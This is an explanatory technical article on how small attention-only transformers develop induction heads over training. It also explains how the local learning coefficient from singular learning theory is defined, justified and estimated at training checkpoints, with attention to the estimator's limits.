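# Tracking the training stages of small attention-only language models with the local learning coefficient

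## The models, the training run and the question

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process the positions of a text in parallel and move information between them through attention heads. A full transformer alternates layers of attention heads with feed-forward blocks, or MLPs, which work on each position separately. An attention-only transformer has no MLPs. This is a drastic simplification, but it lets researchers write down most of what the network computes, and small attention-only models have become a common test case for studying how trained networks work internally.

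Such a model acquires its abilities over time and at an uneven pace. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed a two-layer attention-only model through training and divided the run into five stages, using one number that describes the geometry around the model's weights. The group centres on Timaeus, a research organisation, and the University of Melbourne. To judge the five stages, readers need to know what the model does, how its parts can work together, and what earlier researchers had found in models of this type.

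### Predicting the next token

A model reads text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the first k tokens of a text (its context), the model outputs a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides each by their sum, which turns them into probabilities. The loss at position k is the cross-entropy between that prediction and the token that in fact came next:

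$$\ell_k = -\ln p(t_{k+1} \mid t_1, \dots, t_k)$$

The loss uses the natural logarithm, so its unit is the nat. A prediction that gives the right token a probability of 1 has a loss of zero, and one that gives it about 37% (1/e) has a loss of one nat. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 5,000 tokens has a loss of ln 5,000, or about 8.5 nats, on every prediction. Small differences matter, because a drop of 0.1 nats in the average loss means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the right tokens rises by about 10%.

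The overall loss is the average loss over all positions in many texts. Each training step computes how the loss on a small batch of texts changes with each weight, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one step.

### What an attention head does

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic, gives the account of attention that later work relies on. It describes a transformer as a set of components that all read from and add to the residual stream, a running vector at each position. The stream at a position starts as the embedding of its token, a list of numbers the model learned for that token. Every head adds its output to the stream, and at the end an unembedding matrix converts the stream into logits.

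Take a single head and write $x_i$ for the stream at position i. The head multiplies $x_i$ by one matrix to get a query, and the stream at every position j up to i by another matrix to get a key. The dot product of query and key is the attention score, and a softmax over all positions j turns the scores into weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. The head then adds to position i:

$$h_i = W_O W_V \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, x_j$$

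The query and key matrices (the QK part) determine which positions the head takes information from, while the value and output matrices (the OV part) determine what information it takes and how that affects the destination. The two parts have their own weights and can be studied separately. If one records the attention weights on a text and holds them fixed, the logits of an attention-only model become a linear function of the tokens, apart from the rescaling by layer normalisation.

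An attention head has few dimensions compared with the residual stream, so it reads from and writes to only a small part of it. A head in a later layer can therefore read nothing that an earlier head writes, or it can read exactly the directions the earlier one writes to. Elhage and colleagues call the second case composition.

### How two heads copy a pattern

A reader who sees the four tokens "Ada Quill met Ada" would guess "Quill" next. A two-layer model can make the same guess with two heads, even if the name Ada Quill never occurred in the training text.

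In the first layer, a previous-token head at each position attends almost entirely to the position before it. At position 2, it copies information about "Ada" into the stream, which now encodes both "this token is Quill" and "the token before was Ada". At position 3, it adds "the token before was Quill".

The induction head is in the second layer. Its keys use the previous-token head's output, while its query at position 4 uses the current token, "Ada". The query therefore matches the key at position 2, the only position preceded by "Ada", so the head attends there. The OV part copies the token at that position, which raises the logit of "Quill". When nothing earlier in the text matches, induction heads mostly attend to the first token, which is a special start marker in the models of Elhage and colleagues, and have little effect.

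One layer of ordinary attention cannot do this, because the score between the last "Ada" and "Quill" would depend only on those two tokens and their positions. The first head has to store information about what preceded "Quill" at that token's position. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition because the earlier head alters the later head's keys.

The previous-token head and the induction head together form the induction circuit. The trained model of Hoogland and colleagues has two of each. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) lists the previous-token heads as 0:1 and 0:4 and the induction heads as 1:6 and 1:7, with layers and heads numbered from zero.

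### From bigrams to induction heads

Elhage and colleagues started with the simplest case, a transformer with no attention layers, and worked up to deeper models. With no attention layers, the model only multiplies the embedding by the unembedding, so its prediction depends only on the current token. At best, it can reproduce bigram statistics, meaning how often each token follows each other token in the training text, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Deeper models keep this direct path from embedding to unembedding, and it still encodes part of their bigram statistics.

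A model with one attention layer can also learn skip-trigrams, patterns of the form "A … B C" in which an earlier token A changes the odds that C follows B. For example, if "keep" appeared earlier and the current token is "in", "mind" becomes more likely. An attention head stores these patterns in two factors, one linking A to B (where to attend) and one linking A to C (what to predict), which leads to characteristic errors. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

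Induction heads appeared in models with two layers. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, one first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token and fed the keys of several second-layer heads. To test their interpretation, they gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Statistics from the training text are useless on such input, but those second-layer heads still attended to the token that had followed the current one in the earlier copy.

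These models had already finished training. A second Anthropic paper, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), studied when induction heads form by examining 34 transformers over the course of training. Its main measure was the ICL (in-context learning) score, the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th. A more negative score means the additional context helps the model more.

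In every model with more than one layer, the score changed abruptly from a gain of less than 0.15 nats to one of about 0.4 nats, then stayed roughly constant for the rest of training. In the same window, induction heads formed and the loss curve showed a small bump. One-layer models had no such bump and formed no induction heads. The authors call this the phase change. They first place it between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, but their later section on model details gives about 1 to 3 billion for the small models.

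The timing alone does not prove that induction heads cause the gain. Olsson and colleagues noted that both might arise because the model first learns to combine layers at this moment, with induction heads only one of the results. In one experiment, they changed the architecture so that each key became a trainable mixture of a position's own key and the previous position's key, which lets a single layer perform induction. One-layer models then also went through the phase change, and two-layer models went through it earlier. In another, they removed one head at a time from trained models (ablation). In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning, as measured by the ICL score, came from the induction heads.

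The case is strong for these small models, but for large models Olsson and colleagues had no ablations and claimed only suggestive evidence. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports ablations on models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. With all induction heads removed, the two smaller models predicted synthetic token sequences at chance level, and the largest did much worse but still beat chance. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, did little harm. These results support the case for larger models, though they come from artificial sequences, not the whole range of text that the ICL score covers.

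The two-head account is also somewhat idealised. In a comment printed with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research described a replication in two-layer attention-only models. He reported the effect of replacing a head's real attention scores with idealised ones. For the previous-token head, an exact previous-token pattern recovered 99% of the difference in loss between removing the head and leaving it intact. For the induction head, exact matches on one preceding token recovered about 65%, and matches on two preceding tokens added another 10%, which leaves about a quarter of that head's contribution unexplained by simple matching.

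### Memorised and in-context n-grams

An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens, so a bigram is a sequence of two. Papers on small transformers use "bigram" for two different things that a model can learn.

A memorised n-gram is common in the training text, and the model stores its continuation in the weights. The model that completes "Barack" with "Obama" needs no earlier mention of either name. An in-context n-gram is an estimate that the model makes afresh from the text in front of it, by counting which tokens followed the same n−1 tokens earlier on. For bigrams the estimate is

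$$\hat p(y \mid x) = \frac{\text{number of times } y \text{ followed } x \text{ in this context}}{\text{number of times any token followed } x \text{ in this context}}$$

An induction head that divides its attention equally among all earlier matches mixes their successors in exactly these proportions. *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* (2023) describes induction as learning bigram statistics "on-the-fly". The weights in this case hold a procedure that works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training.

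Olsson and colleagues give an example in which the procedure gives the wrong prediction. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs" comes before "Dursley" twice and then before "Potter". The loss on "Potter" rose during the phase change because the model had begun to predict from bigrams earlier in the context, and so expected "Dursley" again.

The distinction matters when comparing results, because "learns bigrams first" may mean that a transformer memorises bigram frequencies from the training text or that it counts bigrams in the current context. Memorised bigrams need no attention, whereas counting them in context takes two layers in a standard attention-only transformer.

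### The model and its training run

Hoogland and colleagues chose a two-layer attention-only transformer so they could compare their results with those of Elhage, Olsson and their co-authors. Their model is smaller than the small models of Olsson and colleagues, which had a residual stream of width 768 and 12 heads per layer.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Attention layers | 2 |
| Heads per layer | 8, each of width 32 |
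| Width of the residual stream | 256 |
| Context length | 1,024 tokens |
| Vocabulary | 5,000 tokens |
| Positional embedding | learned; enters queries and keys |
| Layer normalisation | before each attention layer and before the unembedding |
| Trainable parameters | 3,355,016 |
| Training | 50,000 steps, 100 contexts per step |
| Data | about 5 billion tokens from the Pile, in one pass |
| Optimiser | AdamW, learning rate 0.001, weight decay 0.05 |
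| Learning-rate schedule | none |

The embedding and unembedding matrices, which are tables with one vector per token, hold 2.56 million parameters, about three quarters of the model's total. The sixteen attention heads together have just over half a million.

The vocabulary has 5,000 tokens, cut down from the 50,000 used for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Hoogland and colleagues made the cut to keep the model small, and they suspect it affects their results. With fewer distinct tokens, each bigram is more frequent, which may make the early bigram stage stand out more than it would with a full vocabulary.

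Positional information enters only the queries and keys, so a head can use position to choose where to attend, as a previous-token head must, but does not copy it along with the token.

The training text is a filtered selection from the Pile, a large public collection of text for language models. Each step processes 102,400 tokens, so 10,000 steps correspond to about one billion. The optimizer, AdamW, is a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight and also shrinks all weights slightly at each step (weight decay). The learning rate stayed constant, so a schedule change cannot explain a sudden turn in any measured curve. In the small models of Olsson and colleagues, the rate rose over the first 1.5 billion tokens, a period that overlaps with the phase change. Hoogland and colleagues saved 5,000 checkpoints, one every 10 steps, and ran most of their analyses on every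 tenth checkpoint. They also trained a one-layer version with 3,091,336 parameters for comparison.

### Two questions

Olsson and colleagues based their measures on a hypothesis. Scoring heads for induction requires already knowing what an induction head is, and the bump in the loss curve marks only one episode of training. These measures would miss learning that leaves no visible mark on the loss curve and that nobody has yet devised a score for. Hoogland and colleagues therefore asked whether stages can be found without knowing beforehand what the model learns in them. They looked for the behaviour and the heads that go with each stage only after finding the stages.

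The other question is whether the stages measured in a real training run match those derived from theory. For attention models much simpler than this one, mathematicians have derived an order of learning from the equations of gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps.

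## What the local learning coefficient measures

Hoogland and colleagues found their training stages using the local learning coefficient (LLC), a number that describes the shape of the loss around a given set of weights. The LLC comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models whose weights can vary without changing what the model computes.

A neural network's weights can be changed in many ways without changing the loss. For example, doubling every entry of an attention head's value matrix and halving every entry of its output matrix leaves the head's output the same. The more ways there are to change the weights near a point without changing the loss, the more degenerate the point is, and the LLC measures this degeneracy.

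### How fast the low-loss region shrinks

Let L(w) be the population loss, meaning the average over the whole distribution of text and not just over a sample. Take a local minimum w* and a small ball around it in which no weights have a lower loss. For a tolerance ε, let V(ε) be the volume of the weights in the ball whose loss is at most L(w*) + ε. As ε goes to zero, so does V(ε), and Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, defined the LLC as the exponent λ in the law that the volume follows:

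$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\ln \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

Here c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is a positive integer. When m = 1, halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so it takes λ more bits to specify the weights to the tighter tolerance. A low λ means that the low-loss region shrinks slowly as ε decreases and the minimum is highly degenerate. Lau and colleagues treat λ as a measure of complexity because a high λ means the weights have to be specified precisely.

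For example, if the loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the weights with loss at most ε form a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so the exponent λ is 1.

For $w_1^4 + w_2^4$, substituting $w_i = \varepsilon^{1/4} u_i$ turns the condition $w_1^4 + w_2^4 \le \varepsilon$ into $u_1^4 + u_2^4 \le 1$. The area of this new region doesn't depend on ε, and the original region's area is $\varepsilon^{1/4} \cdot \varepsilon^{1/4} = \varepsilon^{1/2}$ times as large, so λ = 1/2.

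The loss $w_1^2 w_2^4$ is zero along both axes, so its low-loss region is a cross whose arms reach the edge of the ball. To keep the integral simple, replace the ball by the square from −1 to 1. When $|w_2| \le \varepsilon^{1/4}$, every $w_1$ in the square qualifies, and beyond that $|w_1|$ can be at most $\varepsilon^{1/2}/w_2^2$. The area is

$$V(\varepsilon) = 4\left(\varepsilon^{1/4} + \int_{\varepsilon^{1/4}}^{1} \frac{\varepsilon^{1/2}}{w_2^2}\,dw_2\right) = 8\,\varepsilon^{1/4} - 4\,\varepsilon^{1/2}$$

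The first term dominates for small ε, which gives λ = 1/4. At ε = 0.0001, the three areas are about 0.0003, 0.04 and 0.76.

For a product of powers $w_1^{2k_1} w_2^{2k_2}$, λ is the smaller of $1/(2k_1)$ and $1/(2k_2)$, and m is 2 if they tie and 1 otherwise. A real network's loss is not a product of powers, but if it is analytic, a theorem by Heisuke Hironaka guarantees coordinates in which it locally becomes one. The exponents in those coordinates give λ after a correction for how the coordinates stretch volume, so λ is always rational.

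λ depends on the point where it is measured. Near (0, 1) the loss $w_1^2 w_2^4$ behaves like $w_1^2$ and λ is 1/2, while near (1, 0) it behaves like $w_2^4$ and λ is 1/4. λ can also depend on the size of the ball. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes that a larger ball can never raise λ, because the most degenerate minimum inside it determines the exponent. For example, a ball around (0, 1) with a radius above 1 reaches the axis $w_2 = 0$, which lowers λ from 1/2 to 1/4.

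### Why λ is neither curvature nor a parameter count

A basin can be made wider and shallower without changing its LLC. For the loss $a w_1^2 + b w_2^2$ with positive a and b, the low-loss region is an ellipse of area $\pi\varepsilon/\sqrt{ab}$. Making the basin 100 times steeper in both directions divides this area by 100 at every ε, but the area is still proportional to ε, so c changes and λ stays at 1. For this reason, Hoogland and colleagues advise against picturing a low LLC as a wide, shallow basin.

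Lau and colleagues prove more generally that no smooth, invertible change of coordinates alters λ. By contrast, merely rescaling the weights can change measures based on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The Hessian also fails to distinguish some degenerate points. For example, it is zero at the origin for both $w_1^4 + w_2^4$ and $w_1^2 w_2^4$, although the first function's LLC there is twice the second's.

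λ is also commonly read as half the number of "effective" parameters, which is correct as long as the loss is either quadratic or flat in each direction. If d weights each have their own quadratic term, λ is d/2, and it falls by 1/2 for each of those weights that instead has no effect on the loss. A weight that enters the loss as a fourth power contributes only 1/4, so $w_1^2 + w_2^4 + w_3^4$ has λ = 1, the same as with two quadratic weights, even though all three weights affect the loss.

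λ also does not measure how complicated a task is in itself. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one weight w between 0 and 1 and the output $w^8 f_1(x) + (1 - w^8) f_2(x)$, where $f_1$ is the identity function and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. If the true function is the identity, the best weight is w = 1, the squared error grows quadratically around it, and λ = 1/2. If the true function is the lookup table, the best weight is w = 0, the squared error grows as $w^{16}$, and λ = 1/16. The lookup table takes far longer to describe than the identity, but it has a lower λ because this model needs far less precision in its weight to implement it.

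### The free energy formula

The main argument for λ as a measure of complexity comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian learner does not settle on one set of weights. It starts from a prior distribution φ(w) over all weights, and after n samples it holds a posterior distribution proportional to $e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)$, where $L_n$ is the average loss on those samples. The free energy of a region W of weight space is

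$$F_n(W) = -\ln \int_W e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw$$

so a region with low free energy has a high posterior probability. Watanabe's free energy formula approximates it for large n, with w* as the best point in the region:

$$F_n(W) \approx n L_n(w^*) + \lambda \ln n$$

A rough argument shows why λ appears. Weights contribute much to the integral only if their loss is within about 1/n of the minimum. The volume of such weights is about $c\,n^{-\lambda}$ when m = 1, so the integral is roughly $e^{-nL_n(w^*)} \cdot c\,n^{-\lambda}$. Taking minus the logarithm gives the formula plus a constant, −ln c. Curvature affects only that constant, which matters less as n grows.

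The formula requires the loss to be a negative log-likelihood and analytic (locally equal to a convergent power series). It also requires a technical condition called relative finite variance, which holds automatically if some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable it is to assume relative finite variance for real data.

### How the posterior jumps

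Suppose that solution A is simple but inaccurate, and that solution B has a loss lower by 0.01 and an LLC higher by 5. B gains 0.01n in the first term and loses 5 ln n in the second. The two free energies are equal when

$$\frac{n}{\ln n} = \frac{5}{0.01} = 500$$

which happens near n = 4,170. At 1,000 samples B's accuracy is worth 10 nats and its complexity costs 34.5, so nearly all the posterior mass sits on A. At 10,000 samples the gain is 100 nats against a cost of 46, and nearly all of it sits on B. The change is abrupt: only 1,000 samples to either side of the crossing, the odds are already more than 5,000 to one. Watanabe's theory describes Bayesian learning in such models as a sequence of these jumps, the singular learning process.

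A jump of this kind lowers the loss and raises the LLC. The posterior can also move to a solution with the same loss and a lower LLC, which *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) calls a "Type-B" transition. Here the first term of the formula cancels, and the second favours the simpler solution by an amount that grows with n. The posterior can start out on the more complex solution only if the smaller terms, such as the prior's contribution, outweigh that advantage at low n. For example, if the LLC falls by 2 and the constant term rises by 10, the posterior switches when 2 ln n = 10, at about 148 samples.

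This second kind of move matters because Hoogland and colleagues found one stage in which the estimated LLC of the two-layer language model fell. The loss also fell during that stage, so the equal-loss case does not describe it exactly. They point out that a lower LLC at constant loss would reduce the free energy, but they leave a full theoretical account of such stages as an open problem.

### Polygons in a toy network

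The results above concern Bayesian posteriors. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) were the first to test whether gradient training jumps in a similar way, using a far smaller network. The network is trained to reconstruct six inputs after compressing them into two hidden dimensions. Each input has a column of two weights, which can be drawn as an arrow in the plane. At many of the points where the gradient vanishes, the tips of some arrows form a regular polygon and the other arrows are zero.

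The LLCs (λ) of the main polygons can be calculated exactly. The pentagon has a loss of 0.06874 and λ = 7, and the hexagon has a loss of 0.04819 and λ = 8.5. The hexagon's λ is 1.5 higher because it fixes one more arrow (two weights) and its bias (one weight), and each fixed weight adds 1/2.

With these values alone, the posterior should switch from pentagon to hexagon near n = 445. Chen and colleagues also estimated the prior's contribution to the constant terms, which moved the prediction to 601. When they sampled the posterior at many values of n, with ten datasets for each, the switch occurred between 600 and 700. The theory therefore worked at a finite sample size, but only with a constant that the short form of the formula omits.

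Next they trained the same network by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each update from a small random batch of data. They started it near a high-loss polygon with four corners so that it would pass through several solutions. Fewer than half of the 30 random seeds produced a transition. In those runs, the loss stayed on plateaus that matched the calculated polygons, and each drop in loss came with a rise in the estimated LLC. The estimates had flaws, including negative values at the most degenerate plateaus, but they ranked the solutions correctly.

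The jumps in the posterior and the jumps in SGD training did not match one to one. The jump from pentagon to hexagon, the most distinctive in the posterior, never appeared in training. Chen and colleagues state that the two kinds of jump need not be related. They propose a weaker claim, called the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that whenever training jumps from one solution to another, the posterior also makes that jump at some sample size. Their free energy calculations supported this for all but two of the observed jumps and were inconclusive for those two.

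In a second case, *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to infer a linear rule, drawn from a fixed set, from examples in the context. A model can solve this with ridge regression, a general method that works for any rule, or it can memorise the set and reach a lower loss. With sets of intermediate size, the models first moved towards ridge regression and later towards memorisation. Carroll and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity that shifts during training, and report that LLC estimates support the explanation. The order matches the free energy formula, but it is weaker evidence for the mechanism, since any process that finds simple solutions sooner would produce the same order.

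### Where the analogy with training breaks down

In the formula, n is the number of samples, whereas training is measured in steps. *On the Dynamics of Inference and Learning* (2022) explains that the amount of data and the amount of training are different quantities because a network can go through the same data many times. In the SGD runs of Chen and colleagues, for example, the network moved from polygon to polygon while n stayed at 1,000.

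Hoogland and colleagues' language model was trained on each sample only once, so the number of samples used grew with the number of steps, but a step number is still not equivalent to a sample size. The posterior after n samples counts them all equally, whereas the model's parameters at a given step result from one small update per batch, and the size of those updates depends on the learning rate.

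Gradient descent also has to move a single point through the space between distant regions, whereas the posterior can shift its mass from one to another as n grows. Chen and colleagues suggest that high loss between two solutions, or distance alone, can keep training from making a jump that the posterior makes.

One way to connect the two is through the noise in SGD. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) sets out assumptions under which SGD samples from a Gibbs distribution, where the probability of a set of weights falls exponentially with its loss divided by a temperature. The batches must be much smaller than the dataset, the gradient's statistics must vary slowly, and the noise must be equal in all directions. The temperature is then proportional to the learning rate divided by the product of dataset size and batch size. *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*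 (2025) puts forward the related hypothesis that SGD with a fixed learning rate minimises a free energy whose temperature rises with the learning rate.

An experiment by Lau and colleagues is consistent with this account. They trained ResNet18, an image classifier, and found lower LLC estimates at higher learning rates and smaller batch sizes, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs. A higher temperature acts like a smaller n, which gives more weight to simplicity.

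However, this connection does little to explain a sequence of stages. It describes the distribution that training settles into. With a constant learning rate, batch size and dataset, the temperature is also constant, so nothing corresponds to n growing within a single run.

The result closest to a proof concerns moves at equal loss. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) analyses gradient descent with added random noise when the learning rate is very small and the loss is already zero. In the earlier example $w_1^2 w_2^4$, start on the axis $w_1 = 0$, where λ = 1/2. The noise keeps pushing $w_1$ slightly off zero, and the gradient that pushes it back also has a component along the axis. On average, this drives $w_2$ towards zero with strength $2/|w_2|$, which grows without limit as $w_2$ shrinks. The weights reach the other axis, where λ = 1/4,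 and stay on it.

Larsson extends this to general analytic losses and finds the same pull towards regions of lower LLC. The result is incomplete because he derives a candidate for the limiting motion but does not prove that the noisy process converges to it. He also assumes noise of equal strength in every direction, which AdamW does not provide. Requiring an analytic loss is less of a problem here, since an attention-only model has no ReLUs or other functions with kinks.

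Work on simpler networks suggests that jumps to lower loss and higher LLC do not have a Bayesian cause. Deep linear networks, which are stacks of weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them, learn by moving from one saddle point to the next. At a saddle point, the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) added realistic noise that varies with direction and position, and found that it does not fundamentally alter this movement between saddle points. Gradient descent can therefore produce steps of rising complexity without sampling from anything like a posterior.

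The theory has been verified for Bayesian learning in small models but remains conjectural for SGD, as *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes a proposal for using the theory more modestly, by treating the neighbourhood of each point on the training path as part of a Bayesian model with a prior centred on that point. The LLC then describes the local geometry regardless of how the weights got there. This is enough for Hoogland and colleagues to compare checkpoints, but they rely on the Bayesian analogy when they treat the flat points of the LLC curve as boundaries between stages.

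## Estimating the coefficient at a training checkpoint

Nobody can calculate the LLC of a working language model exactly. The only known exact method is to find the coordinates that Hironaka's theorem guarantees exist, which is intractable for most networks (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025, *From Global to Local*). Hoogland and colleagues therefore used an estimator from Lau and colleagues, which samples many sets of weights around a checkpoint and measures how much higher their average loss is than the checkpoint's.

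### From volume to average loss

Write w* for the checkpoint's weights and $\ell_n$ for the average loss on n samples. The method draws weights from the distribution

$$p(w) \propto \exp\left(-n\beta\,\ell_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right)$$

The first term favours weights with a low loss, and the inverse temperature β sets how strongly it does so. The second term is a quadratic penalty of strength γ that keeps the samples near the checkpoint. It replaces the small ball in the definition of the LLC. The estimated LLC is

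$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*)\right)$$

where E denotes the average over the sampled weights.

The volume law explains why this should equal λ. Suppose w* is a minimum with multiplicity 1, and let s be a sample's loss minus the loss at w*. The volume of weights with an excess loss of at most s grows as $s^\lambda$, so the density of this volume at s is proportional to $s^{\lambda-1}$. Multiplying the density by $e^{-n\beta s}$ gives a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), and nβ times this mean is λ. The argument ignores the penalty and works only if the samples stay close enough to the minimum for the volume law to hold.

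Lau and colleagues derived the same estimator from the free energy formula. They set β to 1/ln n because Watanabe had shown that, at this value, n times the average sampled loss matches the free energy to leading order.

### The sampler and its settings

Traditional samplers need the gradient over the whole dataset at every step. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) needs only a batch. From the current weights w it takes the step

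$$\Delta w = \frac{\eta}{2}\left(-n\beta\,\nabla \ell_m(w) + \gamma\,(w^* - w)\right) + N(0, \eta)$$

Here $\ell_m$ is the loss on a batch of m samples, η is the step size, and N(0, η) is Gaussian noise with variance η in every weight. The gradient term moves the weights downhill, the penalty pulls them back towards the checkpoint, and the noise keeps them moving. The signs here match those given by Lau and colleagues. Two versions of the step in the appendix of Hoogland and colleagues have a plus sign before the gradient, and an implementation that copied them would send the weights uphill. To save computation, both groups average the batch losses that the sampler has already calculated instead of evaluating the full loss.

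The table compares the settings for three kinds of model. The regression transformer is a small model that Hoogland and colleagues trained to infer a linear rule from examples in its context. Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on the deep linear networks.

| Setting | Two-layer language model | Regression transformer | Deep linear networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per chain | 200 | 5,000 | 10,000 to 50,000 |
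| Steps discarded at the start | none listed | 1,000 | 90% |
| Batch size m | 100 | 1,024 | 500 |
| Step size η | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.00000002 to 0.0000005 |
| Penalty γ | 100 | 13.3 | 1 |
| nβ | 21.7 | 66.7 | about 8,700 to 72,400 |

For the language model, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 independent chains at each checkpoint, so one estimate takes 4,000 gradient steps. About a dozen estimates take about as much compute as the whole training run of 50,000 steps. Estimating the full curve took about 200 hours on one A100 GPU.

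Their value of nβ does not follow the rule β = 1/ln n with n equal to the 5 million training contexts, which would make nβ about 324,000. They replaced n with the batch size, which gives 100/ln 100 = 21.7 and a temperature about 15,000 times higher. They did this because a larger nβ requires a smaller step size, and the gradient term eventually suppresses the injected noise. The chains then need larger batches and many more steps to explore the surrounding region.

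They also reset the random seed before each checkpoint, so the chains always get the same batches in the same order and the same injected noise. Sampling error then shifts neighbouring estimates by similar amounts, which makes the curve over training smoother. When they varied the seeds for the regression transformer, the curve kept its overall shape but had more scatter, and the standard deviation between seeds averaged 4.2. A smooth curve isn't evidence that the estimates are accurate, because an error common to all checkpoints wouldn't make it less smooth.

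### Three ways a chain can fail

To check a chain, Hoogland and colleagues plot the running estimate after each step, which should level off before the chain ends. They show three ways in which this goes wrong:

- **Divergence.** The gradient term is too large, the steps become numerically unstable, and the estimate explodes.
- **Non-convergence.** The step size is too small, and the running estimate has not settled when the chain ends. Lau and colleagues warn that even a slow upward slope at the end can mean a serious underestimate.
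- **Escape.** The penalty is too weak, and the chain moves to weights with a lower loss than the checkpoint, which makes the estimate negative.

A smaller step size or a shorter chain can prevent an escape, but the chain may then explore too little. A larger γ also restrains the chain, but Lau and colleagues caution that it can overwhelm the gradient of the loss, so that the samples no longer reflect the local geometry. For difficult cases they recommend a γ between 1 and 10, a smaller step size and longer chains. The language model's settings are instead a γ of 100 and chains of only 200 steps.

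In their tuning guide, Hoogland and colleagues advise making γ as small as possible without letting chains escape, and β as large as stability allows, up to 1/ln n. They tune on the final checkpoint and then check earlier ones, where chains may diverge under settings that work well at the end of training.

### How local the estimate is

In the plots of Hoogland and colleagues, the estimates for the two-layer model appear on an axis marked from 75 to 150, so 100 is a typical value. Dividing by nβ gives the average excess loss of the sampled weights:

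$$\frac{100}{21.7} \approx 4.6 \text{ nats}$$

This increase is very large. Uniform guessing has a loss of only 8.5 nats, and the decreases in test loss over the five stages add up to 4.47 nats, so the sampled weights are on average worse than the checkpoint by about as much as the model improved over all five stages. Lau and colleagues estimated the LLC of the same architecture at the same temperature. Neither paper's appendix mentions a further scaling factor, so the conversion is right unless the code contains one.

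The theoretical LLC is defined in the limit of zero excess loss, and samples whose loss is 4.6 nats above the checkpoint's are far from that limit. At these settings, the estimate is better understood as measuring how much the loss rises when noise of a certain size disturbs the weights.

The penalty limits the size of that noise. If the loss were completely flat, each weight would vary around its checkpoint value with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{\gamma} = 0.1$. Now take a direction in which the loss rises as $\kappa x^2/2$, where κ is the curvature. The samples have variance 1/(nβκ + γ) in this direction, so it adds

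$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n\beta\kappa}{n\beta\kappa + \gamma}$$

to the estimate, instead of the 1/2 that it adds in theory. With the language model's settings, a direction adds only half that amount when κ = γ/(nβ) = 4.6, and still less when it is shallower. Unlike the theoretical LLC, the estimate therefore depends on curvature.

If the penalty dominated in every direction, the estimate would be proportional to the trace of the Hessian, a standard measure of curvature. Hoogland and colleagues compared the estimate with the trace in the regression transformer and found that they often moved in different directions. But γ/(nβ) was 0.2 there, 23 times lower than in the language model, so the result may not apply to the language model.

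Without any degeneracy, the LLC would be half the parameter count, or about 1.68 million. At nβ = 21.7, an estimate that high would require an average excess loss of about 77,000 nats. Any estimate at this temperature is bound to be a tiny fraction of the parameter count, so the gap between 100 and 1.68 million is weak evidence of how degenerate the model is.

Comparisons between checkpoints are more informative, but they need care because the estimator subtracts the checkpoint's own loss. Between steps 8,500 and 17,000, the test loss fell by 0.40 nats and the estimated LLC rose by 8.62, which is also 0.40 nats when divided by 21.7. If the loss on the sampling batches fell by the same amount, the average loss of the sampled weights hardly changed, and nearly all of the rise in the estimate came from the checkpoint's lower loss.

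Between steps 6,500 and 8,500, by contrast, the estimate fell by 1.57 as the test loss fell by 0.18 nats. On the same assumption, the loss of the weights sampled around the checkpoint fell by about 0.25 nats. That is more than the fall at the checkpoint itself, and it can't be seen from the loss curve alone.

### Checkpoints that are not minima

The theory defines the LLC at a local minimum, and a checkpoint is usually not one. While the loss is still falling, some direction in weight space still lowers it. Even late in training, batch noise and a constant learning rate keep the weights moving, and weight decay pulls them away from the points where the loss alone is lowest.

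Hoogland and colleagues concede that their checkpoints violate the conditions of the theory. They are surprised that the estimator works at all when a checkpoint is far from a minimum, because one would expect the chains to move to lower loss. They speculate that it may measure the LLC of a different function that has a critical point at the checkpoint, but leave the question open.

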